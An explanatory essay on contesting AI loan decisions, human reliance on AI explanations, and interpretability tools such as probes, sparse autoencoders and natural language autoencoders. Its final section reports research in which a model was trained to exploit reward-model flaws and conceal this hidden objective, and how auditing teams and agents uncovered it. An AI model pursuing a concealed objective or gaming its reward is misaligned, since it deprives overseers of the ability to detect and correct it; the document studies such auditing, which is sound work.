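Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. One is that equally good models disagree about the applicant. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a bank could train 100 models in the same way and find that they are about equally accurate overall but disagree about one applicant. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that such models may rate the same patient as low, medium or high risk, and so recommend monitoring, hospital admission or intensive care.

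Suppose 60 of the bank's models would refuse our applicant and 40 would approve. Only one decision is epistemically correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about this person. In general, if the bank picks one of the models at random,

probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the bank can't defend its refusal on such evidence unless it has a good reason to prefer the model it chose. But the 40 models that favor approval may be wrong, so the split seems a better reason for a fresh review than for an automatic reversal. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, because 100 models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

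A bank that rents a language model can run the same version 100 times, though it can't train 100 versions. If the model has a 0.80 probability of refusing our applicant, about 80 runs will end in refusal and 20 in approval. By the same arithmetic, at least 20 of those runs are wrong, and the applicant can fairly complain that luck played a part. But the bank could remove the disagreement between runs by always taking the more likely answer. The lower limit on wrong runs would then fall to zero without any decision becoming more accurate.

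Comparing language models from different suppliers would be a more demanding test. The bank would have to show that the models judge its own loans equally well. Even then, the models would not meet Freiesleben and colleagues' definition, which requires them to come from the same selection process.

How much a model's answers vary between runs depends on the model and the task. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) asked a range of models the same questions three times. Depending on the model, between 92.3% and 100% of questions got the same answer every time. One model, JEV, scored about 88% in every run, but its answers to 24 of the 1,273 questions changed between runs. A model's overall accuracy can therefore stay steady while it changes answers that matter a great deal to individuals.

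Models may vary more from run to run when they make judgements. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 configurations of language models about responsibility and other moral questions in healthcare, ten times each. The median share of runs giving a model's most common answer ranged from 63% to 84% across questions. The models answered on five- or seven-point scales, so some of the differences between runs were small. A choice between approval and refusal might vary less.

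*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that combining several models and letting the group abstain reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. A bank could similarly send an application to a loan officer whenever its models or repeated runs disagree. Whether this would help depends on the officer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, reports that earlier research had mostly not tested whether disagreements between models affect people's decisions.

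### Wrong data

An applicant has a much stronger case if the bank used false information. For example, one of the two late payments might belong to someone else with the same name. If the applicant can prove this and the model approves the corrected application, the bank would have to doubt its own model to uphold the refusal.

A counterfactual explanation is a poor way to find such errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank happens to tell her that she needed a ratio below a certain level, she can work out that hers is already lower. If it tells her something else, the error stays hidden. They recommend instead showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

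A language model can misread a correct record. For example, it might miss that the applicant's letter says a temporary contract has become permanent. The model's explanation of its decision can help the applicant notice such errors, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model decided. If the explanation mentions three late payments when there were two, the applicant can see that something has gone wrong. The bank would still have to find out whether the misreading affected the decision.

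The bank can't settle that with one new run, because the model approves one run in five even without the correction. An applicant who submitted the same application five times would have a 67% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). The bank has to compare many runs of each version, or the probabilities if the supplier discloses them. It should also correct only the error, because other changes in wording could also affect the result.

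### Overlooked facts

A decision can be reasonable given the information on the form and still be wrong about the person. Our applicant may have paid late because of three months in hospital and since returned to a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence if taking it into account would change the correct decision. In their other example, a school accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay.

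They prove that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average with extra information than without it. This supports a rule that lets people add facts to their case. But the rule doesn't help everyone, because an applicant may have every fact against them and still repay the loan after winning the lottery.

An explanation can show a person which facts are worth adding to their case. Huang and Grote describe a patient, Yaojun, whom a model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern makes sense, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. A counterfactual explanation would show him that the prediction depended on his diet, and he could reply that the pattern doesn't fit his case. To do so, he would need to know a good deal about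 nutrition and his illness.

A scoring model has no field for a stay in hospital, so the applicant has to persuade a person. A language model can read a letter about the stay and decide again. This is an advantage, but the proof about ideal predictors doesn't cover a model that also responds to irrelevant details. Several of the language models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested favoured loan applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English, so the letter might win approval because of its style. The bank could check by giving the model a letter of similar length and tone that contains no new facts.

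### Reasons that a decision-maker may not use

In discrimination cases, by contrast, a counterfactual explanation can be strong evidence. If an applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, Huang and Grote think this may be enough to demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if its prediction was accurate.

Huang and Grote count a decision as contestable if the evidence is enough to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections aside and ask what would justify a reversal, so the two accounts don't really contradict each other.

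Even so, an explanation may supply only part of the argument. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination case over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual explanation could show that a better test result would have led to an interview. Behm would also have had to show that his illness caused the poor result and had little bearing on the work. His good reports from earlier jobs supported the second point.

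Like the bank, an employer can tell the truth but disclose only a harmless counterfactual, such as that one more year of experience would have reversed the decision, when a change of race would also have reversed it. A model might also favour white men without favouring white people or men in general, so testers have to try changing several characteristics at once. With ten suspect characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 1,023 possible combinations of changes.

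Removing a detail from a language model's input may change the probability of a decision without clearly reversing it. Withholding our applicant's postcode lowers the probability of refusal from 0.80 to 0.50. The bank can't truthfully say that it would have approved the loan without the postcode, but the postcode greatly reduced the applicant's chances, which should be enough to justify a review.

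### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test several on the model. This would have let Behm test the personality score and race separately, and kept the employer from steering the search towards harmless answers. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest something similar, which they call what-if access. They also want people to be able to see the data used about them, add facts, and learn how much equally good models disagree about their case.

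They argue that the GDPR may already give people in the European Union rights to this evidence, because it lets them contest solely automated decisions and express their point of view. The Court of Justice stopped short of this interpretation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where it didn't require the company to let CK verify its explanation.

People may not know which questions to ask, so Huang and Grote recommend case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, who could use earlier complaints to learn where a model tends to fail. Case workers employed by the bank would have a conflict of interest, so a regulator or an independent body could employ them and charge lenders for the service.

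The bank would have to pay for the queries and would probably want to limit them. With enough answers, somebody could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants could also learn how to game the model, and Huang and Grote note that privileged people are usually best placed to do so. But a few queries are of little use if a language model's answer to the same application varies at random. With ten queries, our applicant could submit the application five times with the postcode and five times without it. They would expect about four refusals with the postcode and two or three without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the bank disclosed the probability of refusal, one query with the postcode and one without would be enough.

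A bank that rents its model would also need the supplier to keep the old version available and reveal the model's probabilities. Testing for disagreement between models would cost more, because each model would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accuracy. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender can't afford to support the right to contest, it may be questionable whether the lender should automate the decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

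### Explanation cards

People who want recourse also need to know under what conditions an explanation holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank who learns that $14,000 would have secured a loan. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34, assuming that being two years older won't matter and that having more than $14,000 won't hurt her application. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false.

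They propose that an explanation should come with a card that states its limits in plain language. The provider looks for a range for each feature, such that the model approves everyone who falls within all the ranges. In their example, based on old German loan data, the advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger amount, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might.

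Günther and colleagues prove that people cannot reliably infer anything about the model's wider behaviour from a counterfactual that holds neither for small changes to the suggested data nor for similar applicants. The range in which it holds may also be too narrow to be useful, and the card would show this.

SHAP scores need similar warnings. In the loan example from the start, the probability of refusal would fall from 0.80 to 0.30 without the late payments, a drop of 0.50. Their score is only 0.40 because it is an average, so an applicant who reads it as the expected drop could underestimate the change. Günther and colleagues found a more serious case in a model of heart disease. The SHAP scores for age were higher for older patients, yet raising one patient's age lowered the predicted risk. Their SHAP card, designed for doctors, also shows how much the prediction itself changes.

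Cards are more useful for recourse than for contesting a decision. The applicant may find the warning about checking accounts absurd, but it describes how the model behaves and can't show that the refusal was wrong. Günther and colleagues also leave it to future studies to test whether cards prevent misunderstandings. The method is designed for tables of data, and a letter has no upper and lower limits. For a language model, a bank could try many rewordings of the letter and report how often the result stayed the same, which would be an estimate and not a guarantee.

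Whoever provides the explanation has to do the extra analysis, though text templates could automate the writing. A bank that buys its credit software would depend on the seller. Günther and colleagues suggest that sellers could include cards in the information that the EU's AI Act will require them to give users of high-risk systems, and that banks could then use the cards when explaining a decision to an applicant.

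## Do explanations help the people who supervise decisions?

A bank can have a loan officer check the language model's decisions before sending them out, instead of waiting for applicants to complain. For example, the officer sees a recommendation to refuse a loan, with an explanation that cites two late payments and a modest income, and then accepts or overrules the recommendation. Doctors, recruiters and caseworkers who use AI are in a similar position.

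People who supervise a model's decisions can accept wrong advice (overreliance) or reject correct advice (underreliance). Explanations could reduce both mistakes if they helped people tell good advice from bad.

Early experiments, on simpler AI systems, were discouraging. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of people and AI, as Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues recount in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people often decided no better with an explanation than with the AI's prediction alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by language models also increased reliance but not accuracy, and that the persuasive ones made people take longer to decide.

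Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception in 2023. Explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises their finding. Our loan officer can check in seconds whether an application lists two late payments. But judging whether the late payments outweigh a permanent job takes about as much thought as deciding the case from scratch, so the officer may just accept the explanation.

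### A higher average, but fewer errors caught

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw responses from a fictional assistant called Theta, which gave the wrong answer half the time. Some responses included a paragraph of supporting details, and some included links to sources. Without links, the results were as follows (the last two rows are calculated from the first two):

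| Theta's answers | Participants correct without an explanation | Participants correct with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Half right, half wrong | 44.5% | 47.7% |
| 90% right, 10% wrong | 62.7% | 72.1% |

Explanations raised average accuracy because participants followed Theta's right answers more often, but they also caught fewer of its wrong ones. With these figures, average accuracy rises whenever Theta is right more than about 30% of the time. A bank that measured only its officers' average accuracy would therefore conclude that explanations had helped, and the apparent benefit would grow with the model's accuracy.

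Participants caught few errors even without explanations, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. They were also poor judges of the explanations, rating the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 on a seven-point scale and for right answers at 5.52.

The explanations in this experiment gave reasons to accept the answer, but did not necessarily describe how a model had reached it. Most experiments with language models test explanations of this kind, so they show whether a convincing argument helps people, but not whether a faithful account of the model's process would.

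### Trials with doctors

Experience only partly protects doctors from bad medical advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

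Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult GPT-4o about invented cases. The researchers planted serious errors in one group's advice, and that group reasoned significantly worse than the group with error-free advice.

Doctors also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, so physicians who had followed it more often would probably have done better. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors with AI again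 showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

These trials tested access to AI advice, so they can't isolate the effect of an explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases. The first group worked without AI. The second received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third received it as the first of five ranked possibilities with short justifications, and the fourth received it with step-by-step reasoning.

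The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The other two forms of advice did not reliably improve accuracy compared with working without AI.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a model's right diagnoses more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning (91% to 94% of the time) than when it gave little or no explanation (81% to 90%). The difference was less clear for wrong diagnoses, which they followed about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but the results for wrong diagnoses offer little support for this.

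GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 16 correct diagnoses instead of 15. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjustment for whether the model was right, but it was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases in which all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, which again suggests that they relied on it too little.

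Radiologists were worst at catching errors when they saw the ranked list. They followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a list of five possibilities looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of others.

Explanations had a much larger benefit in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test. People answered 72.5% of them correctly with a language model's explanation and 48.5% with only its prediction. With explanations, they also recovered from wrong predictions more often than with any other kind of help, though less than half the time. The questions test reasoning about short texts, so people can check an explanation against the text. That fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding about the effort of checking. Explanations of a diagnosis or a loan decision may be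 harder to check, because the decision may depend on facts that aren't in the file.

### Sources, contradictions and doubt

Showing people the evidence can make checking easier. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources helped whether Theta was right or wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 73.4% when it was right and from 21.8% to 31.8% when it was wrong. When Theta gave both links and an explanation, participants caught only 23.1% of its errors. Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a link.

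Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that showing sources with a model's answer carries a risk. They gave 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

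Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their mistakes but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they disagreed with the model, what they did depended heavily on what they thought of its sources:

| Situation | Desirable response | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right | Switch to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
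| Doctor right, model wrong | Keep the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage could be about the right disease without showing that the model's answer was correct. But the second row contains only 48 decisions, and the doctors judged the sources after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The study also had no group without sources, so part of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

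The sources in Kim and colleagues' study were mostly accurate, so they could contradict Theta's wrong answers. But in Chanda and colleagues' study, the model built its answers from the passages that the doctors saw. A source is probably a better check on a model's answer if someone has chosen it independently of that answer. For a loan officer, the applicant's original documents would be a better check than extracts the model has picked.

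People can also notice that an answer is wrong when its explanation contains a contradiction. Theta once answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, participants were correct 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

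A model's answers can also express uncertainty. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can make people rely on the answers less, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026). In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), highlighting the uncertain parts of a response helped people resist bad advice. They also seemed to follow good advice less, although that decline was not statistically significant. If a warning makes people more sceptical of all advice, a bank that uses it will replace some overreliance with underreliance.

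To find out which has happened, the bank would have to give its officers a test that includes some wrong recommendations and count how many they catch. It can't find out by asking them how much they trust the model, because the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on AI (Spillner et al., 2026, cited in Lukassen et al.).

It could also make officers record their own decision before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces overreliance, but according to *Is That Clear?*, people tend to like such measures less. Deciding first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much more when the suggestions came before the doctors had formed their own ideas.

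### Does human control depend on explanation?

Many people want humans to keep "meaningful human control" over AI, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Such control means that people must be able to understand and direct what happens, and be responsible for it, instead of just approving it. Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, calls explanation "a necessary input" to this control. Brand argues that people are in control only if they can take responsibility for a decision, which requires being able to justify it. Explanations let them justify acting on an AI system's output.

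This is a reason to want explanations even if they don't improve accuracy. But an officer could justify a refusal from the application alone, without knowing how the model reached its recommendation. A false explanation could also make the officer feel able to justify a decision that really depended on the applicant's postcode.

Control also requires people to notice when the model is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give clinicians false hope of spotting such errors for individual patients. For example, a heatmap can highlight part of a scan without showing which feature of that part affected the model's output. Clinicians may then assume that the model used whatever feature they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended relying on thorough testing of models instead.

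Unlike a heatmap, a language model can name the feature it supposedly noticed, but its explanation may not be faithful. The newer trials still give little evidence that explanations help doctors catch wrong advice, though they suggest that explanations can help doctors accept correct advice. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection doesn't rule out that benefit.

Showing officers an explanation doesn't prove that they can exercise the oversight that the European Union's AI Act will require. A record of how often they overrule wrong recommendations and how often they overrule right ones would be better evidence.

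### Arguments instead of recommendations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the AI and its reliability and those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a remedy of the second kind, called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against several options and a person chooses between them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach of "recommend and defend".

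*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It proposes restricting a model to giving arguments, so that a doctor, for example, would see the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis but no final answer. Several models could also argue for different views. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests basing such systems on computational argumentation, a field that represents arguments and the conflicts between them in a form that programs can process. Both papers set out a position without testing it on people.

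The proposal may not avoid the problem of faithfulness. An officer can judge whether two late payments are a good reason to refuse a loan without knowing what influenced the model, but a model that marks down poor districts might also write weaker arguments for applicants who live there. The officer would then get a slanted picture even if every argument were true. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

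Experiments have tested parts of the proposal. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of five groups had 25 people, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones:

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
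|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of its reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven or even eleven points could be due to chance. Participants who said they already knew the solution did worse with arguments on both sides (61.5% correct) than with the answer alone (80.0%). Those figures come from even fewer judgements, but they are a reason to be cautious about giving such arguments to experts. Participants also found one-sided arguments helpful more often (83.0%) than two-sided ones (72.4%), so a bank that followed its officers' preferences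 might choose the more misleading kind.

Palod and colleagues still showed participants the model's answer. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested what happens without a recommendation. In their experiment, 290 people in the United Kingdom judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others had help prepared in advance with GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time.

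Benk and Miller measured how well people could tell real themes from false ones, and separately how much evidence they required before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes that someone accepts and F is the share of false ones, then

ability to tell them apart: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

evidence required: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose one fraud investigator accuses 70% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones, and another accuses 80% and 42%. Their ability is almost the same (a d′ of about 1.05), and if half the suspects are guilty, both are right about 70% of the time. But c falls from 0 to −0.32, because the second investigator accuses people on weaker evidence and so accuses more innocent ones.

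Recommendations had a similar effect on Benk and Miller's participants. Among people who got only a recommendation, c, which measures how much evidence they required, was 0.19 lower than among people who worked alone. It was 0.34 lower among those who also got an explanation, and 0.21 lower among those who got a recommendation and could explore alternatives. When people could explore the evidence without a recommendation, the difference was only 0.09, which may be due to chance. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge didn't affect how much evidence they required.

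Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The participants who worked alone were very cautious about accepting a theme, so requiring less evidence wasn't necessarily a mistake. Whether it matters depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and we can't determine that for loans or diagnoses from word puzzles. People without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a bare recommendation.

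Neither experiment tested the whole proposal, in which a language model writes arguments on both sides and experts decide without seeing its answer. Neither involved recruiters, caseworkers or loan officers. If a bank tried it, Benk and Miller's results suggest that it should hide the model's recommendation completely, since letting people explore alternatives didn't cancel its effect. The bank should also check the arguments for slant. It could give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, and see whether officers who read the arguments approve fewer applicants from poor districts.

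## Can looking inside a model find faults that tests miss?

A loan officer sees one application at a time and may never notice that the model gives lower scores to applicants from a whole district. An auditor who has the model's weights can search the network itself for such a fault. Two cases that predate language models show why people expected such a search to find faults that did not show up in test scores.

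### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk came from a project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of program on hospital records to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced the strange rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

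The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that sent these patients home because of the prediction would have withheld the treatment that made the prediction true. The accuracy score did not reveal this danger because the patients in the test data had also received intensive care.

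The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that they couldn't see. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a readable model that graphs the effect of each factor separately. It was about as accurate as the opaque alternatives, and it clearly showed the effect of asthma.

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar fault in a program that recognised horses in photographs. They used a form of feature attribution that scores every pixel, and the high scores fell on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test data carried this tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the program labelled it a horse. CleanTechnica's *How To Know If Artificial Intelligence Is Working How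 We Want It* (2022) describes how a medical model could make the same mistake by recognising skin cancer from an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of tumours.

Testers could have found both faults without explanations, by changing the asthma entry in a record or pasting the tag onto other pictures. But nobody had a reason to run those tests until the explanations pointed to asthma and the tag.

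### How an auditor reads a language model

Language models have no asthma column to inspect, so an auditor starts from the activations. Suppose the auditor suspects that the bank's model works out how poor an applicant's district is. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces as the "dumbest possible technique". The auditor runs the model on many applications from poor districts and many from rich ones, and averages the activations of each group. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example:

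| | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average for poor districts | (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.88 |
| Average for rich districts | (0.1, 0.2, 0.0) | 0.08 |
| A new application | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.68 |

Subtracting one average from the other gives (0.8, 0, 0.4). This is a concept direction, a direction in activation space along which the network represents a concept. The auditor scores an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results. The new application scores 0.68, above the midpoint of 0.48, so the probe classifies it as coming from a poor district.

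A successful probe shows at most that the activations contain the information. The postcode is in the application, so we should expect the activations to contain some trace of it, but the model may never use it in the decision. The probe might instead be measuring something else that differs between the two groups, such as the length of the letters.

Probes also find only the concepts that the auditor thought of. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to produce a list of concepts without such guesses. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation h as a sum:

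h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training favours sums in which nearly all the strengths are zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives the feature a label, such as "poor neighbourhoods".

The label given to a feature is a guess and can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. It also recounts that different teams mapping the same model got different features. Good quality scores don't guarantee that a label is right, because the usual measures often can't distinguish what a network has learned from patterns that also appear in networks with random weights.

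The number of feature activations is another problem. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of them, many about grammar or particular words. They tried averaging the activations over a whole message before looking for features. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, the ordinary features were mostly about arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description 77% of the time. But it picked the right message from ten candidates only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones, so averaging loses detail.

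An auditor can use activation patching to find out whether the model uses a piece of information. The auditor prepares two applications that differ only in the postcode and records the model's activations for both. Then they run the poor-district application again, but replace one of its activations with the matching one from the rich-district run. Suppose the probability of refusal is 0.80 with the poor postcode and 0.50 with the rich one, and the replacement lowers it to 0.56. The replaced activation then accounts for (0.80 − 0.56) / (0.80 − 0.50), or 80%, of the postcode's effect.

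A patch can miss a part of the network that matters, or make an irrelevant part seem to matter. If the network carries the same information along several routes, replacing one route may not change the output even though the model uses that route. Mixing two runs can also put the network into a state that no real application would produce, and the output may change for that reason alone. A result for one pair of applications also may not hold for another.

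### Turning activations into sentences

The results of these methods still need expert interpretation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation into ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation's original numbers from that description alone. Both are first trained on summaries written by another language model. Further training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately.

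The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them in other ways. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written another word, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers. When they added the difference to the model's activation, the model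 usually stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that the description had captured part of the model's plan.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby words. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no text to compare with a claim about what the model suspects or intends. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

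The reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims. Deleting a true claim from a description tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Computing demands also limit the method. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so translating a whole transcript is impractical if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

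### Searching for faults that researchers have planted

To test whether such tools help auditors, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it.

The hidden objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The developers trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 flaws that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate or scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and conceal this. A user might notice chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong, but would have no reason to connect it with the lack of advice to see a doctor.

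The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The result suggests that access helped, but it doesn't show that reading activations explains the three teams' success, because they could also search the training data and find the invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that, in later experiments, Bricken and colleagues had AI agents audit the same kind of model. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but not with one trained on other data. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the documents.

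Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools. It had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Neither the natural language autoencoder nor the sparse one had been trained on the invented documents:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding natural language autoencoders | Effect of adding sparse autoencoders |
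|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable benefit |
| The first stage, with the invented documents | No benefit, since searching alone worked well | No reliable benefit |
| All stages | Agents found the root cause more often | No reliable benefit |

When the agent succeeded, it typically asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known flaws in reward models. The autoencoder had started as a copy of the audited model, so it could bring out knowledge already stored in that model's weights.

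But the descriptions didn't help the agents find significantly more of the odd habits. Agents still found those mainly by talking to the model, and used the descriptions to work out what the habits had in common. Results also depended on which layer the autoencoders were trained on. Descriptions from a later layer covered individual habits but never reward models, so an auditor who had picked that layer would have missed the root cause.

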